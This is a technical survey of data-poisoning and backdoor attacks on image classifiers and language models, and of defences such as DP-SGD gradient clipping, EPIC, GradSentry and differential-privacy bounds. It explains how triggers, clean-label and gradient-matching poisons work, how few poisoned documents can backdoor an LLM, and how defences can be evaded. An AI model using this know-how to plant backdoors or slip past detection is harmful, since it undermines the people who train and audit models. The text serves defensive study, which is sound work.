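# Defences against data poisoning and backdoors: gradient shaping, differentially private augmentation, STRIP, and how each fails

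## How poisoning and backdoors work, and where a defence can act

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds to some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to break into the computer that runs the model. Developers gather training data from websites, users and public repositories, so an attacker may only need to post images online and wait for a collection program to find them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists both real and laboratory cases. In one real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from the users who were supposed to teach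 it language. Most of the research, though, concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

### How training lets an attacker in

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For an image x the network computes a probability for every possible label, and a loss function L measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. Training repeats one small correction many times. The program draws a batch of m examples and works out for each the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest. It averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

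θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇L(f(xᵢ; θₜ), yᵢ)

θₜ is the parameters after t corrections, f is the network and η is the step size. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent because the examples in each batch are chosen at random. Each example adds one vector to the sum, and the formula doesn't limit that vector's length. An attacker who can change only the data can affect the model only through this sum. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the one element that all poisoning attacks share.

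Training from scratch begins with random parameters. Many developers instead download a network someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own, smaller dataset, sometimes retraining every layer and sometimes only the last. These choices strongly affect how well some attacks work.

### Three goals

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's overall accuracy on test inputs. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) demonstrated this early on with an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a single boundary. They trained it on 100 handwritten digits to tell, for instance, a 7 from a 1, then added one crafted example. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the training data and having only 100 clean examples to outweigh. Developers can easily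 notice this kind of damage, because accuracy falls when they test the model on held-out examples.

Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen test inputs without changing the rest of its behaviour. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She cannot edit the competitor's messages, but she can get her own into the filter's training data by sending them to people inside an organisation. The filter then misclassifies an unaltered message from the competitor, and testing it on other messages does not reveal the attack.

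A backdoor attacker need not choose the victim input in advance, but must be able to put the trigger on it once the model is in service. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set the pattern for attacks with patch triggers, which are small marks covering part of an image. They added marked and deliberately mislabelled pictures to the training set of a traffic-sign detector. The trigger was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting models classified between 90 and 94 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for a detector trained on clean data. However, in the model with the bomb trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, so a buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

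In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a model trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They stamped a square of nine pixels, about 1 per cent of the image, into the bottom right corner of 600 training digits and relabelled them all as 7. The trained model classified 98.86 per cent of clean digits correctly and 99.86 per cent of stamped digits as 7. A model without the backdoor scored 98.62 per cent on clean digits, so a buyer comparing these scores would have had no reason to suspect the backdoored model.

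In the stamped examples the digit varies while the square and the label stay constant, so the square is the best available evidence for a 7, and training strengthens the model's reliance on whatever lowers the loss. This trigger is input-agnostic, meaning that it works whichever digit lies underneath. An attacker can also build a source-specific trigger, which works only on inputs from chosen classes.

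### Poisoning with correct labels

Anyone who checked the poisoned MNIST training set by eye would find hundreds of mislabelled digits. Clean-label attacks avoid this because every poisoned example keeps a label that looks correct.

Shafahi and colleagues poison a network with correctly labelled pictures, using a feature collision. They alter a picture of, say, a frog so slightly that a person still sees a frog, but the network's last internal layer represents it almost exactly as it represents the target, perhaps an airplane. A reviewer labels the picture "frog", and training shifts the boundary between the classes until the picture falls on the frog side. Because the airplane's representation is so close to the picture's, it falls on the frog side too, and the network classifies the airplane as a frog.

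Shafahi and colleagues took a ready-made network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned picture was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. They attribute this success rate to the layer having 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 training pictures, which let the classifier fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. The attack was much harder when they retrained all the layers. In that setting, they altered a picture of a frog to make the network misclassify a target picture of an airplane as a frog. Retraining also changed the earlier layers, so the network grouped the altered frog with the other frogs again, but not the airplane. With about 50 poisoned pictures, each carrying a faint overlay of the target, the attack still succeeded in up to 60 per cent of attempts.

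*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, a poisoning method that does not depend on a fixed internal representation. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with a wrong label, its gradient would push the parameters towards the desired mistake. Gradient matching instead makes barely visible changes to correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. Ordinary training on these images then also teaches the model to misclassify the target, even though the target is not in the training set.

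Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an 18-layer network trained from scratch and 1 per cent of the training images poisoned. The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 1.25 per cent for the feature-collision objective of *Poison Frogs* in the same set-up. Success rates were lower on a separate benchmark that allowed only half as large a change to each pixel. There, the basic version of the attack succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts on the same type of network and 8 per cent on a different type for which the attacker had not prepared. Preparing the poison on several network types at once raised success on that second type to 35 per cent.

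### Who trains the model

In the *Witches' Brew* experiments, the attacker acts only through the data, by changing a small share of the training images. The victim trains the model, using random starting values and batches that the attacker cannot predict. Hong and colleagues also limit the attacker to the data. Their attacker may know the model and training data in full and may choose how many poisoned examples to add and when, but cannot alter the training procedure or directly change the parameters.

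The attacker in *BadNets* is the trainer. A customer who lacks computing power sends a dataset and a network design to an outside company, and accepts the finished model if its accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The company can poison the data, change the training settings or set the parameters by hand. In a second version of the attack, the victim downloads a backdoored model from a public collection, and the backdoor can still have some effect after fine-tuning. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones, accuracy was 74.9 per cent on unmarked Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs that carried the original trigger.

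Which precautions make sense depends on what the attacker can access. Cinà and colleagues note that an outside trainer gains little from indiscriminate poisoning, because the customer would reject a model with poor accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who can edit a released model needs no poisoned data, in which case searching the training set would find nothing. Gao and colleagues design their defence for a customer who has the finished model and a small set of clean examples, but has never seen an input containing the trigger. They assume the attacker has full access to the training data and the model.

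### What to measure, and what to guarantee

Two numbers describe most experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempts on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, Abbasi and colleagues write the two as

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]  and  attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = y*]

where T puts the trigger on an input and y* is the label that the attacker has chosen. If the test images come from all classes, the second formula credits the attacker with images that belonged to class y* anyway. A ten-class model with no backdoor would score around 10 per cent, given equally common classes, so a defence that brings the rate down to 10 per cent has done about all it can. In targeted poisoning an attempt is one training run aimed at one chosen input. The 90 per cent for gradient matching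 comes from ten combinations of poison and target, each tried on eight freshly trained networks.

Both numbers hold only for the attack tested in the experiment. A defence that reduces the success rate of older attacks to zero may do nothing against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

Differential privacy offers a different kind of assurance, a mathematical bound that holds whatever the attacker writes into an example. Computer scientists devised it to protect people whose records enter a database. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single example, and a training procedure M that uses random numbers, so that its result is a matter of probability. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

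Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give a tighter bound. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1, but for ε = 10 it exceeds 22,000 and the bound rules out almost nothing.

To apply this to poisoning, we can take S to be the set of all models that misread a particular stop sign. Suppose that training on clean data has a 1 per cent probability of producing such a model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, training on the same data with one poisoned example raises that probability to at most about 2.7 per cent, whatever example the attacker uses. The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so it doesn't protect a customer whose model was trained by an untrustworthy supplier. It also covers only one changed example, so a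 separate calculation is needed for an attacker who plants fifty.

### Three places to act

Some defences filter suspicious examples out of the training set, and others inspect a finished model for a backdoor, reconstruct its trigger or repair its parameters. A defender can also leave the poison in place and intervene at one of three points: when an example contributes its gradient, when the program assembles the training images, or when the finished model receives an input.

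| Where the defence acts | What the defender must control | What the defender must hold | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient | The training program, down to each example's gradient | The training data, poisoned or not | DP-SGD, which limits the length of each gradient and adds random noise |
| The training data | The preparation of the images and labels that go into training | The training data, poisoned or not | Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of images and of their labels |
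| The input at run time | The inputs on their way to the model, and the right to query it several times for each | A few clean examples and the model's output probabilities | STRIP, which flags an input if its prediction barely changes when other images are blended into it |

Defences that modify the gradients or the training images do not require the developer to know which examples are poisoned. They need no trusted data beyond what the developer needs to measure accuracy, but whoever trains the model must be honest. A customer who buys or downloads a finished model cannot use these defences and must rely on inspecting the model or its inputs.

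A run-time test suits that customer because it doesn't require access to the training data or parameters. It still needs clean examples for comparison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and describe such a trusted set as a standard assumption in the field. The test also relies on finding a trigger, so it can't detect targeted poisoning, in which the model fails on an unaltered picture.

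## Gradient shaping: clipping and noising each example's gradient

Since poisoned data can affect a model only through the gradients it produces, Hong and colleagues proposed modifying the gradients instead of trying to identify the poisoned examples. A data filter relies on an assumption about how poison behaves, and an attacker can choose poison that violates it. The filter RONI, for example, is based on the assumption that a poisoned example lowers the model's accuracy, so it misses targeted poisoning, which leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Training loss doesn't reliably reveal targeted poisoning either, because a poisoned network can finish training with a loss about as low as a clean network's.

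Whatever form the poison takes, it has to steer training somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. Hong and colleagues argue that poisoned gradients are longer than clean ones on average and point in a different direction. A defence against many kinds of attack should therefore limit the length of each gradient and reduce the difference in direction, which they call gradient shaping. (In 2024 Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping*, gave the same name to GRASP, an unrelated method that makes backdoors harder to reconstruct from a finished model.)

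### How poisoned gradients differ from clean ones

Hong and colleagues measured the difference on FashionMNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), they averaged the gradients of the poisoned examples and, separately, those of the clean examples. They compared the two averages by the ratio of their lengths and by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

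Some of the poison worked by feature collision, a term the researchers use more broadly than in the frog and airplane attack, for any poisoned example that contradicts what the clean data teach. They laid a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress, at varying strengths, and kept the label "dress". In the first experiment, they added 100 such pictures to 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats and trained a simple linear classifier from scratch. In the second, they used the same 100 poisons to retrain a small neural network that had already learned all ten categories.

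In both cases the poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the cosine similarity between them was negative, so their directions were partly opposed. The ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length was larger in the retrained network, because a network that already classifies the clean pictures well has short gradients on them. As the coat became more opaque, both measures fluctuated less, and in retraining the cosine similarity moved towards −1.

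The other mechanism is feature insertion, in which the model learns something new from the poison that the clean data do not contradict. For this case, Hong and colleagues used a backdoor, putting a white square in the corner of 1 per cent of the training pictures and labelling them all "coat". They then retrained the same network for 20 epochs. The poisoned gradients again stood out in length early on, but the difference faded, and by the end both the ratio and the cosine similarity were approaching zero.

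We would expect this, because an example's gradient shrinks as the model comes to fit it. Once the network has linked the square to the label, the stamped pictures produce almost no loss and so almost no gradient. A defence based on gradient length therefore has to act in the first epochs, before the backdoor is in place and its gradients stop being unusually long. Hong and colleagues did not test their defence against a backdoor. Their later experiments cover two indiscriminate attacks and one targeted attack. For most of the other published attacks they list, they inferred the gradient differences from the attack's mechanism without measuring them.

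### One step of DP-SGD

To put gradient shaping into practice, Hong and colleagues borrowed an existing algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, designed it to stop a trained model from revealing individual records in its training data. One step goes as follows. The program draws a random batch of about m examples and computes a separate gradient for each:

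gᵢ = ∇L(f(xᵢ; θₜ), yᵢ)

It shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C, the clipping norm, and leaves the others as they are:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, divides by m, and moves the parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/m) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I))

The last term in the brackets is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every parameter, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 0 and a very large C, the step is an ordinary gradient step.

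Suppose that every clean gradient in a batch has length 1 and that one poisoned example has a gradient of length 7.5. Without clipping, the poisoned example moves the parameters in its direction as far as seven or eight clean examples could if their gradients all pointed the same way. Clipping with C = 1 leaves the clean gradients unchanged and shortens the poisoned one to length 1, so it has no more influence than any other example. The attacker can respond by adding more poisoned examples. Eight whose gradients point the same way add up to a length of 8 after clipping, slightly more than the single unclipped gradient. The attacker now needs eight poisoned examples instead of one, but eight is still a small number in a training set of thousands.

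The clipping norm C affects both how much a poisoned example can outweigh a clean one and how fast the model learns. At C = 4, the poisoned gradient would keep a length of 4, against 1 for each clean example. At C = 0.1, both would be clipped to 0.1, so they would still count equally, but each step would be a tenth as long and the model would learn more slowly. Hong and colleagues tried norms between 0.1 and 8, a range that contains the median size of the parameter updates they observed in training. Clean gradients also shrink during training, so a norm that fits the first epoch becomes too loose later.

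Gradient shaping has to clip each example's gradient before averaging. Developers often clip the average gradient of a batch for reasons unrelated to privacy, as Abadi and colleagues note. This does much less against poisoning, because it scales down the whole average and leaves the poisoned examples' share of it unchanged.

Abadi and colleagues add the noise to hide whether any one example was in the data. A single example can change the gradient sum by at most C, and noise on the scale of σC obscures a change of that size. Hong and colleagues instead use the noise to disturb the common direction of several poisoned gradients.

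A meaningful privacy guarantee takes a lot of noise. Abadi and colleagues give an example in which each batch contains 1 per cent of the data, training runs for 10,000 steps and δ is 0.00001. A noise multiplier of 4 then gives ε ≈ 1.26. Hong and colleagues seldom used so much noise. Many of their runs clipped gradients without adding noise, which gives no privacy guarantee, and one of their main settings had a noise multiplier of 0.01. They did not calculate ε, and they acknowledge that DP-SGD helped even in settings without meaningful privacy. Most of their evidence therefore comes from tests of particular attacks and is not backed by the proved bound described in the next section. Their noise multipliers are also hard to compare with those in other papers, because the algorithm in their appendix omits the factor C from the noise.

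### Against flipped labels and single poisons

Hong and colleagues report damage as a relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy of the model trained on clean data. A drop of 0.1 in a model that was 80 per cent accurate means a loss of 8 percentage points. They use the same measure for how much the defence reduces accuracy.

The simplest indiscriminate attack they tried was label flipping, which means adding ordinary pictures with the wrong label. They trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats, using a private version of Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. The number of poisoned pictures they added ranged up to 40 per cent of the number of clean ones. At 40 per cent, the relative accuracy drop was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with a clipping norm of 4. Smaller norms did no better, and adding noise made the drop larger again.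 The average ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length fell from 2.527 to 2.221.

Clipping more than halved the damage from poisoning, but the damage was small. The classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time, and clipping saved it between one and two percentage points of accuracy against an attacker who had supplied more than a quarter of the training pictures.

The results against targeted poisoning were more impressive. Hong and colleagues used the clean-label attack from *Poison Frogs* and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. They trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs, then retrained it for 50 with one poisoned example added. Their standard was generous to the attacker: an attack succeeded if the model misclassified the target after any of those 50 epochs and lost no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy.

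On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records to be sorted into 100 types of customer, the attack succeeded against a linear classifier in 46.58 per cent of cases. A clipping norm of 0.1 cut the rate to 9.33 per cent, with a relative accuracy drop of less than 0.1. A looser norm of 4 with a noise multiplier of 0.01 gave a similar rate of 8.97 per cent. On FashionMNIST, the attack succeeded against a small network in only 1.33 per cent of cases with a clipping norm of 1, at an accuracy drop of 0.04. A norm of 2 with a noise multiplier of 0.8 stopped the attack completely.

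Results were less encouraging on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three tasks, where Hong and colleagues used a small convolutional network. A clipping norm of 0.1 reduced the success rate of attacks using a single poisoned picture from 50 to 21 per cent, but it also reduced the network's accuracy by 48 per cent in relative terms. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, the success rate was about the same, 21.21 per cent, but the relative drop in accuracy was only 15 per cent. This is surprising because noise normally lowers accuracy, and Hong and colleagues don't explain it.

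They also looked at the gradients in one Purchase-100 attack that succeeded under ordinary training and failed under DP-SGD with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.1. Over the 50 epochs, the poisoned gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as the clean ones under ordinary training, and 1.14 times as long under DP-SGD. The difference in direction between the poisoned and clean gradients also varied less under DP-SGD, with its standard deviation falling from 0.073 to 0.01. This is good evidence that the defence works as they intended, though it comes from a single target.

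### Several poisons at once

Much as in the worked example with eight poisons, Hong and colleagues let the attacker use several poisoned records on Purchase-100. Clipping alone hardly reduced the success rate, which stayed above 94 per cent at every clipping norm they tried. However, lowering the norm from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed for a success from 1.08 to 5.43, while the model lost only about 1 per cent of its accuracy. Norms below 0.1 brought no further benefit.

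The clipped gradients of several poisons can still add up to a successful attack, because each poison contributes up to C in a direction that the others share. These contributions seem more likely to accumulate over successive steps than within a single batch. Hong and colleagues explain that each batch contains more than one poison, but that can't be quite right for these numbers. They trained on 10,000 records in batches of 100, so five or six poisons would usually fall into different batches.

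Adding noise largely stopped the attack but left both models too inaccurate to use. With a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack's success rate against the linear classifier fell to 7.14 per cent, and successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average. In a small neural network, a noise multiplier of 1 reduced the success rate to zero. However, the linear classifier lost 74.8 per cent of its accuracy and the network lost 61.2 per cent.

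The noise is large enough to explain this loss. A linear classifier for Purchase-100 has about 10,000 parameters, and each receives its own random noise. Multiplying a clipping norm of 4 by a noise multiplier of 0.4 gives a standard deviation of 1.6 per parameter, so the full noise vector has a length of about 160. The sum of a hundred clean gradients of length 1 is shorter than that, since its length is at most 100 even if they all point in the same direction.

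Hong and colleagues also note that clean gradients shrink as the model learns, but DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise, so late in training the noise overwhelms the useful signal left in the clean gradients. They suggest measuring the average gradient length in each epoch and adjusting the next epoch's noise accordingly. An attacker would have to control a large share of the data to shift that average much. The change would require extra computation and lose the privacy guarantee, and they left it for future work.

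They also tested what happens when a developer can use DP-SGD for only part of training, for instance because the starting model came from someone else. The table gives their results for the linear classifier on Purchase-100, with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01.

| First training, on clean data | Retraining, with poison | Success rate, one poison | Success rate, several poisons | Average poisons needed |
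|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | DP-SGD | 17.81% | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| DP-SGD | Ordinary | 16.67% | 100% | 3.47 |

A model trained with DP-SGD kept some of its resistance even when the retraining was unprotected. Hong and colleagues conclude that anyone who publishes a model for others to fine-tune would do better to train it with DP-SGD. To explain the effect, they trained two small networks to separate two classes of points on a plane. The network trained with DP-SGD drew a more complicated boundary and was more confident about points close to it, so a poison would have to move the parameters further to change a prediction. This toy problem is weak evidence for a claim about models with thousands of parameters, and the single-poison rates in the table come from fewer than 80 targets each. The last row shows that an attacker with several poisons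 still succeeded every time against the model trained with DP-SGD.

### Thousands of copies of one coat

Gradient shaping failed completely against an indiscriminate attack on linear classifiers that Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published in 2017. Hong and colleagues ran the attack on the same images of dresses and coats they had used for label flipping. With 40 per cent poison and no defence, the relative accuracy drop was 0.178. Clipping norms between 4 and 8 did not reduce the drop, a norm of 2 increased it to 0.217, and adding noise made no difference.

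Hong and colleagues found only three distinct images among the 4,320 poisoned pictures. One coat accounted for 3,970 of them, and two dresses for the other 350. The classifier learned these first and could adjust little afterwards. Throughout training it classified more than 90 per cent of the poisons as the attacker had labelled them, and less than 80 per cent of the clean pictures correctly. Under label flipping, it classified over 80 per cent of the clean pictures correctly, but under 30 per cent of the poisons as the attacker had labelled them.

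Clipping does little against copies of a poisoned picture, because identical pictures with identical labels have identical gradients. In a batch of 300 from this training set, about 79 would be copies of the same coat picture. Clipping limits the length of each of their gradients to C, but they all point the same way and add up in full, while the gradients of the varied clean pictures partly cancel. The ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length rose from 2.497 without the defence to 3.645 with a clipping norm of 4. Hong and colleagues still say that the poison has less influence under DP-SGD, which fits their label-flipping results but not these.

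They call the attack unrealistic, and a developer who removed duplicates before training would catch it in this form. But an attacker doesn't need exact copies, only examples whose gradients point in similar directions, and the experiments with several poisons on Purchase-100 suggest that a handful can be enough. Unlike later attacks, none of these was designed to get around clipping and noise.

### Dropping examples by their gradients

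More recent defences also use gradients to detect poisons, but they remove the suspect examples. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) first took 500 images poisoned by gradient matching and searched for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch, the attack needed only 8 per cent of the poisons. Another attack, in which the victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, needed about 90 per cent. They attribute the difference to the limit on how far the attacker may alter each image. Within that limit, few images can match the target's gradient across all of a network's parameters, but many more can match it in one layer.

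The gradients of the effective poisons also ended up isolated. During training they moved away from those of their own class and towards the target's, but they started at different points and changed in different ways. After a few epochs they resembled neither the gradients of their class nor one another.

The defence, EPIC, looks for this isolation. It trains the model normally for some epochs, then pauses at regular intervals to pick a set of representative examples within each class, chosen so that every other example has a gradient close to that of some representative. It assigns each of the other examples to the nearest representative, and drops any representative with no examples assigned to it from the rest of the training. To save time, it compares only the gradient at the input of the last layer, which captures most of the variation.

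Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using 100 training sets poisoned by gradient matching. The table shows EPIC in its mildest setting.

| Length of training | Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 epochs | None | 25% | 92.48% |
| 40 epochs | DP-SGD | 2% | 70.34% |
| 40 epochs | EPIC | 2.7% | 90.92% |
| 200 epochs | None | 45% | 94.95% |
| 200 epochs | DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% |
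| 200 epochs | EPIC | 2.3% | 92.50% |

Both defences nearly stopped the attack, and EPIC reduced accuracy far less. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also relies on gradient matching. A stronger setting reduced that attack's success rate from 78.54 to 11.55 per cent but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.42 to 88.28 per cent.

The comparison may be unfair to DP-SGD. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), from which Yang and colleagues took the 40-epoch set-up, describes a variant that clips the gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't reduce the poisoned examples' share of it. If Yang and colleagues used the same variant, we learn little from their figures about clipping each example's gradient. The running times would fit that explanation. DP-SGD took 16 minutes, only one more than undefended training, and computing a separate gradient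 for every image usually adds noticeably more time.

Yang and colleagues recognise that an attacker could also get past EPIC with effective poisons whose gradients form a cluster. They expect such poisons to be hard to make and perhaps less effective, but they left for later work how an attacker might choose suitable starting images. The 3,970 identical coats would form a very large cluster, so EPIC would presumably keep them.

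Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this problem by scoring each example separately. Their defence is for developers who fine-tune a large language model on text they don't fully trust. Before fine-tuning begins, the program computes each example's gradient for the model's output layer, the table of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next word or word fragment. That gradient is a matrix, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks it into separate directions with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest, divides each by their total to get shares pⱼ, and computes

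H = −(1/log 16) · Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. They suggest that the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from a poisoned example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions. The program looks for a gap in the distribution of scores and removes the examples above it. Because it measures the gradients before fine-tuning, it avoids the fading that Hong and colleagues saw as their network learned the white square.

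Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. They poisoned one in ten training examples. The attacks succeeded between 49.75 and 99.5 per cent of the time without a defence, and never after filtering. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and it still did so when the share of poisoned examples varied from 1 to 90 per cent.

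The filter also removed clean examples. On WebQA, one of the four datasets, more than two in five of the removed examples were harmless, judging by the reported scores. When Zhao and colleagues ran the filter on data without any poison, it discarded about 11 per cent of WebQA and less than 1 per cent of each of the other three datasets. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, which is modest for a model of that size.

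They also tried an adaptive attack, padding the poisoned examples with ordinary text to make their gradients look more normal. The filter still found all of them. Padding is a fairly mild adaptation, and examples optimised directly for a low score would be a harder test. The attacks also shared the same target output, an added invitation to click a malicious link. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each word or fragment of the answer, so a long and unexpected phrase may contribute many of the extra directions. A backdoor that swaps one short answer for another would contribute fewer, but the experiments did not include one.

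## What differential privacy guarantees about poisoned data

Differential privacy limits every attacker, which a filter like GradSentry can't do, but its definition covers only one changed example, and most attackers would plant more. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) calculated how much of the guarantee remains when an attacker changes l examples. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its random noise, but not the noise values drawn during training.

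### The bound for several poisons

Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's aim with a cost function c, which gives every possible trained model a number. The further a model is from what the attacker wants, the higher its cost. Private training is random, so the attacker can only try to lower the expected cost:

J(D) = E[c(M(D))]

For a targeted attack, we can set the cost to 1 if the model classifies the chosen input correctly and to 0 if it doesn't. J(D) is then the probability that training on D produces a model that classifies this input correctly.

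Let D be the clean training set and D′ the same set after l changes. If no cost is negative and δ is 0, then

J(D′) ≥ e^(−lε) · J(D)

The proof changes one example at a time. Let D₁ be the training set after the first change. For any number a, take S in the definition of differential privacy to be the set of models that cost more than a. Then

Pr[c(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[c(M(D₁)) > a]

The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve of these probabilities for a ≥ 0. The inequality holds at every a, so it also holds for the areas, which gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D₁). One change can therefore shrink the expected cost by a factor of at most e^ε. Each further change can shrink it by at most the same factor, so l changes can shrink it by a factor of at most e^(lε).

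The table shows what share of the clean cost this formula guarantees. The figures are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Poisoned examples | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 altered 500 training images, or 1 per cent of the total. To guarantee that the cost stays at least half its clean value with that many poisoned images, ε must be no more than (ln 2)/500, or about 0.0014.

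A defender can sometimes get a stronger guarantee from the same definition by bounding the probability of the mistake itself, which l poisons can multiply by at most e^(lε). Ma and colleagues cover this case with costs that are zero or negative. In the earlier stop-sign example, with a 1 per cent chance of the mistake after clean training and ε = 1, three poisons can raise that chance to at most 20 per cent, but with five the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is useless. Keeping the chance below one half against 500 poisons would require an ε of no more than about 0.0078, which is easier to reach than 0.0014 but still far below the values that developers normally use.

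DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which weakens the guarantee further. If no model costs more than B, each change can remove an extra amount of up to Bδ before the division by e^ε, and after l changes

J(D′) ≥ e^(−lε) · (J(D) + Bδ/(e^ε − 1)) − Bδ/(e^ε − 1)

With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum for the attacker's cost shrinks with each poisoned example but never reaches zero, so no attacker can be certain of success. With a positive δ, it reaches zero after a finite number of poisoned examples. That number is 13 when ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and the cost before poisoning is 1 (the maximum in this example).

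### What the bound means for a language model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100.

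The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens (words or fragments of words) and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

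The theorem's bound also depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A larger training set makes a small ε easier to achieve, but for a given ε and δ, the amount of clean text surrounding the 250 documents doesn't change the bound.

We can apply the formula to VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In this guarantee, "one example" means a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or an author. Documents were packed into sequences of that length, and some were split across several sequences. The same document could also appear up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate example.

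Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Assuming the two models' tokens are equal in length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens and fill at least 410 sequences. If the documents were scattered through a large collection, most would span two or three sequences each, and together they would affect about 660. If the program also picked each document seven times, the attacker would have altered about 4,600 sequences.

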